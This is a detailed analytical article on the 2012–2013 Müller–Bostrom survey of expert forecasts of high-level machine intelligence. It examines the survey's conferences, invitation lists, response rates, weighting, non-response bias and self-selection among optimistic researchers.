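# The Müller–Bostrom survey of expert opinion on future AI, 2012–2013

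## The survey, its authors and the conferences behind it

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at the University of Oxford, asked researchers in and around artificial intelligence (AI) when machines would match humans at most jobs, how soon far more capable machines would follow, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. Their web form had four questions about the future of AI, three about the respondent and a box for comments. They emailed invitations to four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses.

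The survey's central term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Müller and Bostrom defined as machine intelligence able to do most human professions no worse than a typical person does. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, and for a 90% chance it was 2075. They gave a median probability of 75% that superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would exist within 30 years of HLMI. They gave a mean probability of 31% to an outcome that would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), the short version of the report, gives the looser figures of "around 2040-2050" for an even chance of HLMI and about one in three for such an outcome.

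Müller and Bostrom led with medians for the dates, which keeps a few very late answers from dominating. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2200. The median is 2040 and the mean is 2073. If the fifth person answers 3000 instead, the mean rises to 2233 but the median stays at 2040. Answers about future technology often include a few dates much later than the rest, because a guess can be as late as anyone likes but no earlier than today.

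Müller and Bostrom reported means for the good-or-bad question. Each respondent had divided 100% among five outcomes, and the means of those shares also add up to 100%, while the medians might not. But a mean doesn't show how the answers were spread. A mean of 31% could come from a group in which everybody says about 31%, or from one in which a third of the people say 90% and the rest say close to 0%.

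Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people and received 170 responses, so the response rate (the share of invited people who answer) was 31%. The survey's risk figure is also 31%, by coincidence. A high response rate is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the replies represent everyone invited. If 100 people are evenly split on a question, and 40 reply from one side but only 10 from the other, the response rate is 50% and the replies show a majority of four to one.

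### The authors and their aim

Müller was professor of philosophy at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and held a fellowship at Oxford. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group for large questions about humanity's future, in 2005. Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, recounts in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). From about 2011, AI was a main subject of the institute's work.

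In 2011 the institute secured a second large round of funding from the Oxford Martin School, the university body that had paid for its founding. According to Sandberg, this brought £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, and Müller joined the institute because of that programme. The programme also sponsored the 2011 conference in Thessaloniki and helped organise one of the two Oxford conferences. Müller and Bostrom told respondents that they would publish the results on the programme's website.

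Müller and Bostrom, who wrote the questions, had also helped to run the meetings from which two of their four groups came, and Bostrom was writing a book on the subject. They were open about this. Their invitation to the most cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's book, and they later put the anonymised raw data, the comments and the form online. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had declined to renew the remaining staff contracts. Its closing statement included the survey in a list of key papers on AI safety.

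Müller and Bostrom said they ran the survey because nobody had a good picture of how opinion on superintelligent machines was distributed. Some people worried that such machines would arrive within a few decades, while others ignored the idea or thought it science fiction. They stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions, and they advised readers to treat the results with some caution. But they also described their subject as what "the best experts" believed, and they concluded that experts' view of superintelligence as likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad should be reason enough to study its possible impact before it is too late.

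The two attitudes are more compatible than they first appear. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), an editorial for a journal issue on the subject, Müller argued that even a 3% probability of human extinction justifies research, just as a 3% chance of a crash would be enough to make a passenger leave a plane. He cited the survey directly afterwards. This argument depends little on whether the true date is 2040 or 2070. The survey only has to show that people who know the field do not consider the possibility negligible, so the choice of respondents matters far more than the precision of their guesses.

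Some respondents doubted that the guesses were worth much. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist from Zurich and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, wrote that he found it extremely hard to give informed answers "that go beyond mere guessing". His remark appears in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, an online collection of respondents' comments. It is a serious objection to treating 2040 as a forecast, but a weaker one to studying what experts think. Even so, people may easily change opinions that are largely guesses.

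### The three conferences

Müller organised the conference "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI), held at Anatolia College on 3 and 4 October 2011. The event's web page (PT-AI 2011) lists Bostrom as an invited speaker and a member of the programme committee. It also lists EUCog, a European research network that Müller coordinated, among the sponsors. Müller (2011), in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, counted 52 speakers and wrote that a third of the participants had come from outside Europe. According to the survey, there were 88 participants in all, so well over half had probably given a talk.

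Much of the discussion in Thessaloniki was about the nature of mind. Müller divided the participants into two camps. The larger camp asked which mental properties intelligence requires and whether an artificial system could have them, while the smaller asked how to get more intelligent behaviour without aiming at mental properties at all. He placed Bostrom's talk on the consequences of superintelligence in the smaller camp. Hubert Dreyfus of Berkeley, a critic of AI for some forty years, gave the opening keynote. He warned of a "first step fallacy", the belief that because the first step towards intelligent machines succeeded, the remaining steps lie straight ahead. The audience was not made up of enthusiasts, but Müller noticed that it was becoming more respectable to talk of a "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. In *Introduction*, which introduces the conference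 papers, Müller (2012) observed that people had become much more likely to discuss human-level AI as a real possibility.

The Oxford meetings had a different audience, mostly because of the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The computer scientist Ben Goertzel made the term popular. He recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology, but this emerged some years later.

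In 2012 the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) referred to the work of a small community. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book they edited that year, described AGI research as work that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not tied to any narrow set of problems. They admitted that the field had no agreed definition of its goal, but it was united by shared views. Most AGI researchers thought that bundling special-purpose programs together would not produce a generally intelligent system, and that the problem of general intelligence could already be attacked directly. Mainstream AI researchers, after several failed attempts at thinking machines, had mostly turned to specific tasks, work that the AGI community called "narrow AI".

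Wang (2007) complains in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last revised in February 2026, that many people now equate AGI with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The "AGI group" in the survey's tables was unlike the staff of today's AI companies. Most of the people who gave papers came from universities, and many worked on designs that have little in common with a language model.

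AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence and the first in Britain, ran from 8 to 11 December 2012 at St Anne's College, Oxford. The organisers wrote in their PhilEvents announcement, *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012), that more and more researchers recognised the "necessity – and feasibility" of returning to the field's original goal. Three of the six main sessions of contributed papers dealt with cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind built from cooperating parts, and another with mathematical models of an ideal agent. Bostrom gave one of the four keynotes, on the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

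AGI-Impacts, the companion conference on impacts and risks, took place at the same college on the afternoons of 10 and 11 December. *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* (2012), the announcement on PhilEvents, lists Müller, Bostrom, Sandberg and their colleague Stuart Armstrong as the organisers. They accepted 11 of 39 submitted papers. The keynote speakers were Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Steve Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing program could become dangerous if it began to acquire resources for its goal. The call for papers had covered impacts of every kind, but Müller found that the submissions were mainly about risks and dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal issue.

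Anyone registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts for free, and Müller reported that the vast majority of the roughly 150 participants did. Müller and Bostrom therefore treated the two meetings as one group in the survey. They put that group at 111 people, so the invitations probably missed part of the audience.

The choice of venue affects how many respondents already believed that human-level machine intelligence was possible, and many at AGI-12 surely did. Müller summarized the community's view as the belief that existing approaches are in principle sufficient to reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future. Researchers who thought this impossible had little reason to travel to Oxford for the conference. Still, the comments show that views within the group varied. Eray Özkural, who gave a paper at AGI-12, expected to see machines with human-like cognitive skills soon and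 called the threats imaginary. Leslie Smith, another speaker, wrote that creativity, volition and awareness were "nowhere to be seen" in existing models.

### From the questionnaire to the published chapter

The questionnaire is dated September 2012. Müller and Bostrom emailed their invitations from November 2012 into 2013, so nobody filled it in at a conference. The PT-AI group received it more than a year after the meeting in Thessaloniki, when the talks there had probably lost most of any influence on their answers. The AGI group met while the invitations were going out. The most cited authors were among the last invited, since the list of their names dates from May 2013. The answers therefore came in over at least half a year.

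In September 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a second PT-AI conference, this time in Oxford, where the audience gave Müller and Bostrom feedback on the survey. The three-page short version appeared in the first issue of the magazine *AI Matters* in 2014. In July of that year Müller and Bostrom opened a web version of the form to the public and kept those answers separate from the 170 responses of the invited experts (Müller and Bostrom 2014, *Questionnaire*).

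The full text was not published until later. In December 2015 the institute's website still listed Bostrom and Müller's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) as forthcoming, but it linked to a draft on Bostrom's own site, so readers could use the complete results well before they appeared in print. The final chapter, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out on 18 June 2016 in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller's edited volume of papers from the 2013 conference. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the volume as that conference's selected and invited papers.

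In August 2025 the chapter also appeared on the preprint server arXiv. Search engines and reference managers may now date it to that year, so a careless citation can make the survey look recent. The respondents answered about twelve years earlier, almost a decade before the release of ChatGPT. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading systems, had only just begun its rise.

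## Whom the authors asked and who answered

Müller and Bostrom used a separate list for each of their four groups because there is no register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample. People got onto these lists in very different ways, so "expert" means something different in each group.

### The four lists

The PT-AI list had 88 names, and anyone could get onto it by registering for the conference. According to PT-AI's *Call for Papers*, registration was open to everyone for a fee of 80 euros, or 40 for students. About 15 of the 88 came for a workshop on philosophy and the web. They were on the list because the organisers had told workshop participants, on the PT-AI website, to register for the main conference as well. Müller and Bostrom noted that a number of the people who didn't reply came from this workshop. If none of the 15 replied, the response rate among the other 73 was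 59%, compared with the published 49% for all 88.

Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI group as theory-minded people who mostly do no technical work and often distrust large claims about easy progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the conference speakers in its summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, as a fairly even mix of philosophers, computer scientists and others, such as cognitive scientists.

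Müller and Bostrom listed 111 people for the AGI group, seven of whom had registered only for AGI-Impacts. They announced the survey at the meeting and sent the invitations about ten days later. They describe these participants as committed to the goal of general intelligence but say the vast majority do technical work, so this was not another group of philosophers.

The Greek association (EETN) had about 250 members in April 2013 and admitted only researchers who had published in AI. Müller and Bostrom don't explain why they chose Greece, but the likely reason is that Müller had a post in Thessaloniki. They thought EETN members were very similar in outlook to the most cited authors.

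Müller and Bostrom took the TOP100 group from Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly papers, which ranked AI authors by citations over "all years". They replaced those who had died with the next names on the list and looked up professional email addresses on the web. The group was older and more senior than the average academic, and consisted mostly of technical researchers, many of them American. An all-years ranking favours long careers, because a paper from 1985 had had 28 years to collect citations by 2013, so it is much better at finding people who built a field than people who are about to change it.

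### Personal links and double counting

Each person in the PT-AI, AGI and TOP100 groups received an email with a personal link to the form. Anyone who hadn't replied within ten days got a reminder, and a final one ten days later. The links kept outsiders from answering and let Müller and Bostrom see who had replied.

Müller and Bostrom couldn't get individual addresses for the EETN members, so they sent the invitation and reminders to the association's mailing list and never learned which members had answered. The group's 10% response rate is also less certain than the other three, because nobody knows how many of the 250 members read the list. If only 100 did, the 26 replies would be a 26% response rate.

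Several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them the form only once but counted their answers in every group they belonged to. This is sensible for the figures on each group, but it means those people are counted more than once in the pooled result. The total of 170 is exactly the sum of the four groups' replies (43, 72, 26 and 29), so fewer than 170 people responded. They don't say how many fewer. They also don't explain how the rule worked for Greek researchers who had been to Thessaloniki and were also on the EETN mailing list, where Müller and Bostrom couldn't identify the replies.

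### How two conferences came to supply two thirds of the answers

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Share of all invited | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| All | about 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 100% |

(The PT-AI response rate on the AI Impacts page is 43%, probably because somebody copied the number of replies as a percentage.)

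The two conference groups received 199 of the 549 invitations (36%) but sent 115 of the 170 responses (68%). The EETN group received almost half of the invitations and sent less than a sixth of the responses.

The AGI group received 20.2% of the invitations but supplied 42.4% of the responses, because its response rate was 64.9%, about twice the overall rate of 31.0%. If every group had responded at the overall rate, the AGI group would have supplied 34 responses instead of 72, and the EETN group 77 instead of 26.

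Müller and Bostrom attribute the differences in response rate to acquaintance. The conference participants knew who was asking, while most people in the EETN and TOP100 groups had probably never heard of either man. Consistent with this, 58% of the conference participants replied, compared with 16% of everyone else. But acquaintance doesn't explain why the AGI group replied more readily than the PT-AI group. The AGI participants had just heard about the survey in person, while the PT-AI participants had been home for a year, which may explain the gap. Or the AGI participants may have cared more about the subject. Their reason for replying matters for the results because people who reply out of excitement about HLMI probably expect it rather soon, while those who reply as a favour to an acquaintance could hold any view.

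A later survey offers only thin evidence on whether the 65% response rate in 2012 owed more to enthusiasm or to acquaintance with Müller and Bostrom. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen people at three AI conferences in 2018. One was a joint conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference, and the other two were large mainstream meetings. They had 45 complete responses from 120 people at the human-level AI conference (37.5%) and 119 from 286 at the mainstream meetings (41.6%). These counts suggest that AGI researchers were, if anything, slightly less keen to answer, so acquaintance may explain the 2012 rate better than enthusiasm. But the paper reports completion rates of 50.6% at the human-level AI conference and 37.5% at the mainstream ones, which don't match its counts and would suggest the opposite.

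Müller and Bostrom counted every response equally when they pooled the groups, so the unequal response rates could distort the result. They could have prevented this by weighting each group by its share of the people invited. Each EETN response would then have counted as about three responses, and each AGI response as about half of one.

Weighting each group by the size of its list might not have been better. The EETN group would have made up 46% of the result, far more than Greek researchers' share of the world's AI experts. The list sizes were arbitrary, since they depended on how many people attended a conference (111) or belonged to an association (about 250). Weighting also reduces precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 170 weighted responses would have been equivalent to only about 97 unweighted ones, because the 26 Greek responses would have counted for so much.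 Nor could weighting recover the views of the 224 EETN members who didn't respond. Giving each group a quarter of the result would have been simple and would have cut the AGI share from 42% to 25%, but it isn't based on any theory of who the experts are.

For most questions, Müller and Bostrom also published figures for each group, which avoid the problem. For example, when they asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 29% of all respondents chose whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in software. In the AGI group 46% chose it, supplying about 33 of the roughly 49 votes, while none of the most cited authors who replied (the TOP100 group) did. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would think that a sizeable minority of AI experts believed in the approach, and would miss this difference between the groups.

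The published tables allow only rough reweighting of the four groups, because the group medians don't determine the pooled median. Precise reweighting requires the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom put these online, but in 2026 the page meant for them, PT-AI's *ai polls*, seems to offer little besides a reference to the chapter.

### What the respondents were experts in

Of the 170 responses, 107 (63%) came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers, 14 from psychologists or cognitive scientists and 10 from mathematicians or physicists. The remaining 19 came from engineers, biologists or neuroscientists, people in other disciplines and one person with no academic discipline. The PT-AI group was less of a philosophers' group than the name of the conference suggests, since even if all 20 philosophers belonged to it, they gave fewer than half of its 43 responses.

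Respondents also rated their own expertise from 0 (none) to 9 (expert). The mean was 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the survey's questions about the future of AI. Müller and Bostrom give only these overall means, so readers can't tell whether the most cited authors rated themselves higher than the conference participants did. Self-ratings are also a weak measure of expertise, because a cautious professor may choose a lower number than a confident student.

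Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, criticized the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents, those in the TOP100 group, were leading experts. The largest group came from an AGI conference. Walsh expected these people to be predisposed to early dates for HLMI, and noted that they had also been the most eager to reply. He suspected that experts in AI and robotics outside the AGI community would be more cautious, and ran his own survey to test this.

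The figure of 29 is correct, but it reflects a stricter standard than Walsh used in his own survey. He recruited authors from two selective AI conferences, together with robotics researchers, and didn't ask whether they were among the hundred most cited people in the field. Far more than 29 of the respondents qualify by the more ordinary standard of doing technical research in AI. EETN admitted only published researchers, and most of the AGI group did technical work. These two groups and the TOP100 group supplied 127 of the 170 responses. The dates that eminent researchers predict may also be no more accurate than those of other researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts have no track record in predicting AGI, however well they know AI systems.

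Walsh's complaint about the AGI group is harder to answer. Technical skill doesn't make people's opinions typical of their field, and the AGI group gave the earliest dates for an even chance of HLMI. The most relevant figure is probably 55, rather than 29 or 127. This is the number of responses from the EETN and TOP100 groups, whose members had technical knowledge and whom Müller and Bostrom had not found through a meeting about the nature or future of AI. These responses make up 32% of the sample, which is enough to show that some established researchers took HLMI seriously but is a small basis for a claim about what the field believed. The PT-AI group, which Walsh leaves out of his argument, complicates the picture a little because it was the group with a reputation for scepticism and supplied a quarter of the responses.

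### Choosing a list

Anyone designing a similar survey today still has to start with a list of people that someone else compiled. Conference lists are the easiest to get, and people who have met the surveyor tend to answer. But a conference's theme attracts people with particular opinions. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the conference where people were recruited had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and those at the human-level AI conference expected faster progress.

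Using many conferences weakens the effect. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew its sample from authors and speakers at 21 events, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to trade shows and meetings on AI in government. Pew invited 7,933 people in the United States, confirmed with a screening question that their work related to AI, and got 1,013 responses, about 13%. This approach defines experts very broadly, counting a speaker at a business expo as much as a machine-learning theorist. Pew left the responses unweighted because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, and warned that the results represent only the people who answered. The same warning applies to Müller and Bostrom's pooled median of 2040.

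One advantage of surveying a professional society is that someone other than the surveyor decides who belongs. But societies often keep their members' addresses private, and a message to a mailing list is easy to ignore, as the EETN response rate suggests. Fellows, the members whom a society has honored, are a better target. Walsh describes a 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and heard back from 80, or 41%. The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni got answers from more than twice as many eminent researchers as Müller and Bostrom had, and at a higher response rate. But fellows are mostly senior, so surveying them doesn't solve the age problem of the TOP100 list.

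A citation ranking is hard for a surveyor to bias, and anyone can check it. Müller and Bostrom might have improved their sample with little extra work by counting only recent citations and going further down the list. At the same response rate, a thousand names would have produced 290 replies. The rate would be hard to raise, because prominent people are busy. In the TOP100 group, 29% replied, although Müller and Bostrom had written in their invitation that the survey would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

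The large surveys since then have mostly gone to authors at leading venues. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five top conferences or in one journal. They found addresses for 20,066 and received 2,778 responses. Everyone on such a list has recently published peer-reviewed research, and few are there because they like to speculate. Only 7.6% of the respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The choice of mainstream venues also seems to matter little. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in the previous round, held very similar opinions to the full sample.

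This method lowers the response rate. Grace and colleagues offered $50 and sent at least four reminders, but only 15% replied. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average person on the list, so even a very large survey of authors can include too few of the leading experts Walsh wanted. Inviting a broader group lowers the rate further. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the form, but only 5.3% finished it. Such rates are comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 31% only if each team counted responses in the same way.

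Lists of AI authors can also under-represent sceptics, because people who think the whole enterprise will fail are less likely to make a career in it. According to the 2026 review of forecasting methods, surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Hubert Dreyfus, the keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, would not have appeared in a list of NeurIPS authors. This is a reason to survey a mixture of groups, as Müller and Bostrom did, provided that the surveyor reports each group's results separately.

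A survey designer can also recruit people from several sources and apply the same test to everyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers over several rounds. Its organisers found 272 experts through conference lists, publications, referrals and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A rule like that would have prevented some of the argument about who counted as an expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But an open form has no fixed list of invited people, so nobody can say what share of them did not take part or what they would have answered. For three of their four groups, Müller and Bostrom knew who had not replied and could write to them again.

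## Testing whether the respondents were a biased group

Bias could have entered the survey at two points. First, people who expect fast progress may be more likely to go into AI, or to travel to a conference on general intelligence, so a list of AI researchers may over-represent people who predict early dates (self-selection). Second, the people on the list who reply may think differently from those who don't (non-response bias). Persuading more people to reply can reduce non-response bias but not self-selection, because the extra replies come from the same list. Müller and Bostrom tested only for non-response bias.

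### Dreyfus's refusal and the invitation letter

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of AI who had given the opening keynote in Thessaloniki, wrote to them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and blind to the failure of all work in AI, and he thought that even drawing up such questions was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom printed his answer with his permission and described it as characteristic, but they don't say how many others sent similar replies.

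Dreyfus could have recorded his opinion on the form, which had a box marked "never" under each of the three probabilities. Seven respondents ticked it for the 50% date. But Dreyfus objected to the whole exercise, and someone who thinks a question is misconceived may feel that even answering "never" treats it as a sensible question. A survey like this is therefore most likely to miss the most determined sceptics, though one refusal doesn't show how many this one missed.

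The invitation may have made any bias worse. Müller and Bostrom had wanted to avoid terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They mostly succeeded on the form, although its title contains "artificial intelligence", which was also on their list, and the worst of the five outcomes is labelled "existential catastrophe". But their letter to the most cited authors gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so the recipients learned before opening the form that one of the two senders saw dangers in superintelligence.

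People who shared Bostrom's worry had more reason to help with his book than people who found it silly, so if the letter affected who replied, it probably raised the survey's risk figure. Its effect on the dates is harder to guess, because sceptics like Dreyfus may have ignored it, but so may researchers who expected HLMI soon and looked forward to it.

Müller and Bostrom tried to get doubters to take part by asking the most cited authors to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But the form was a single web page, so anyone who followed the link could read every question, including the one about existential catastrophe, before deciding whether to respond. Müller and Bostrom don't report how many people opened the page and left without responding.

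### The follow-up of people who had not replied

To find out what the non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly selected about a quarter of those in the PT-AI group (11 people) and the TOP100 group (17 people). They sent these 28 people personal emails urging them to respond, explaining that an answer would help the researchers understand the bias. Three replied, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

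Müller and Bostrom left the EETN group out of the test because they couldn't tell which of its members had answered. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, towards early dates. The second reason is weaker because it confuses a bias in the whole group with a difference between its respondents and non-respondents. In an optimistic group, the non-respondents can still be more or less cautious than the respondents. The AGI group also supplied the most answers, so a difference between its respondents and its 39 non-respondents would have mattered most for the pooled result.

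In their chapter, Müller and Bostrom reported the three late replies only as differences from the mean and median of the earlier ones. Adding these differences to the published group figures gives the years in the late replies.

| Late replies | Chance of HLMI | Worked out from the group mean | Worked out from the group median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (one person) | 10% | 2043 − 12 = 2031 | 2023 + 8 = 2031 |
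| PT-AI (one person) | 50% | 2092 − 9 = 2083 | 2048 + 55 = 2103 |
| PT-AI (one person) | 90% | 2247 − 2 = 2245 | 2080 + 169 = 2249 |
| TOP100 (average of two) | 10% | 2034 − 19 = 2015 | 2024 − 9 = 2015 |
| TOP100 (average of two) | 50% | 2072 − 47 = 2025 | 2050 − 25 = 2025 |
| TOP100 (average of two) | 90% | 2168 − 138 = 2030 | 2070 − 40 = 2030 |

Both columns should give the same year, and for the TOP100 pair they always do. For the PT-AI person they differ by 20 years on the 50% date and by four on the 90% date, so there must be a mistake in the published figures. If "+55" is a misprint for "+35", the 50% date is 2083, but the four-year difference would have to come from a separate error.

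The two TOP100 people gave strikingly early 50% dates, averaging 2025, compared with a median of 2050 for their group. The earliest year they could choose was 2012, so neither can have chosen a year later than 2038. This assumes that neither ticked "never", an answer that Müller and Bostrom left out of their averages. The PT-AI person gave a date 35 or 55 years later than the PT-AI group's median.

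Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had "found no support for the worry" that non-respondents expected HLMI later. This is a generous reading of the PT-AI reply. They pointed out that its date was earlier than the group's mean, but a few very late answers had pulled that mean up to 2092, and most of the group gave earlier dates too. The survey's headline dates are medians, and this person expected HLMI later than the group's median, as they had worried non-respondents might.

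Three replies can't settle the question, as Müller and Bostrom more or less admitted when they wrote that the sample was too small for confident judgment. If the non-respondents in the TOP100 group held the same views as the respondents, two of them picked at random would both expect dates before the median one time in four. If 70% of the non-respondents expected dates after the median, this would still happen about one time in eleven. The two early replies are therefore only weak evidence against even a strong bias. The people who replied also weren't a random sample. Twenty-five of the 28 people still didn't answer after a personal appeal, and the three who did may have had weaker objections to the questionnaire than the other non-respondents, such as Dreyfus.

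### How far the missing answers could move the median

Calculating how much the nonrespondents could change a result doesn't require guessing what they think. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives a method that works for medians and other quantiles. Assigning every nonrespondent the lowest possible answer gives a lower bound on the whole group's median, and assigning them all the highest possible answer gives an upper bound.

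In the AGI group, 72 of 111 people replied and 39 did not. The median of 111 answers is the 56th in date order. If all 39 non-respondents had given earlier dates than everyone who replied, they would fill the first 39 places, and the overall median would be the 17th of the 72 answers received. If they had all given later dates, it would be the 56th. The median for the whole group therefore lies between the 17th and 56th answers received, or roughly between their 24th and 78th percentiles. Converting this range into years would require the individual answers, but Müller and Bostrom printed only medians, means and standard deviations for the AGI group.

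In general, if a share *r* of the group replies, the limits on the whole group's median are the points that cut off a fraction 1 − 1/(2*r*) and a fraction 1/(2*r*) of the answers received. With a response rate of 90%, these are the 44th and 56th percentiles, which is close enough for most purposes. At 50% they are the earliest and latest answers, and below 50% there are no limits. The PT-AI group was just below 50%, with 43 replies from 88 people. If all 45 people who didn't reply had expected HLMI earlier than everyone who did, the median would have been one of their unknown dates. The same applies to the EETN and TOP100 groups and to the pooled result. Based on the answers alone, the median for all the people invited could be any year on the form, or "never".

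Shares are easier to bound. About half of the 72 AGI respondents put the 50% date at 2040 or earlier. The share of the whole group who held that view could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the people who gave no answer held it, to 68%, if all of them did. For the most cited authors, the share whose 50% date was 2050 or earlier could be anywhere from about 15% to 86%. The width of such a range always equals the share of people who gave no answer.

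The mean risk estimate for all 549 people invited also has limits, because each answer must be between 0% and 100%. The 170 who responded put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31% on average. If everyone else had said 0%, the overall mean would have been about 10%, and if they had all said 100%, it would have been about 79%.

A bigger survey would not have narrowed these ranges. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on the logic of drawing conclusions from incomplete data, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from problems of identification, which don't. Missing answers are a problem of identification, because inviting more people also means more people who don't answer. If Müller and Bostrom had invited ten times as many people and 31% had replied, they would have known the respondents' views more precisely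 but known no more about the views of the other 69%.

Hardly anyone believes the extreme cases, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the non-respondents, and Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as assumptions become stronger. As a moderate assumption, suppose that a third of the non-respondents agreed with Dreyfus and would have answered "never", and that the rest resembled the people who replied. The median for the AGI group would then move from the 50th to about the 57th percentile of the answers received. For the TOP100 group, where far more people are missing, it would move to about the 66th. The reported median would therefore be a little too early for the AGI group and much too early for the TOP100 group.

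### Do optimists become AI researchers?

These calculations concern people who were on a list but didn't respond. Even if they had all responded, self-selection into the field would remain. AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that this probably makes experts' dates too early. People's expectations of AI depend partly on their knowledge of it, but also on factors such as their general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. People who are already optimistic are more likely to go into AI, and AI researchers who think human-level intelligence is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. AI researchers will therefore tend to give earlier dates than a random group of people who knew as much about AI, and AGI researchers will tend to give even earlier ones. The argument applies to predictions that rest on personal judgment, and AI Impacts thinks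 most predictions about AI do.

AI Impacts looked for evidence in a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, had commissioned. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the cleaned-up version has 65 predictions, including 13 that AGI researchers and 16 that other AI researchers had made since 2000. The median date by which human-level AI seemed more likely than not was 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the others, a gap of 18 years. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least sixty between the least optimistic.

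These figures are rough. A colleague sorted people into groups from personal knowledge and some web searches, and probably already knew some of their predictions. AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier. It also had to interpret loose remarks. For example, someone who says AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, whatever date they have in mind.

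The people in this collection had also chosen to speak up, unlike survey respondents. AI Impacts (2015) gives reasons to expect early predictions to reach the public more often. For example, someone who expects AI within ten years has more reason to talk about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. It estimated that median dates are less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. This bias wouldn't create a gap between AGI researchers and others if it affected both groups equally. The dataset page also lists interviews in which Alexander Kruel asked people for their views. The gap there was even larger, with a median of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers.

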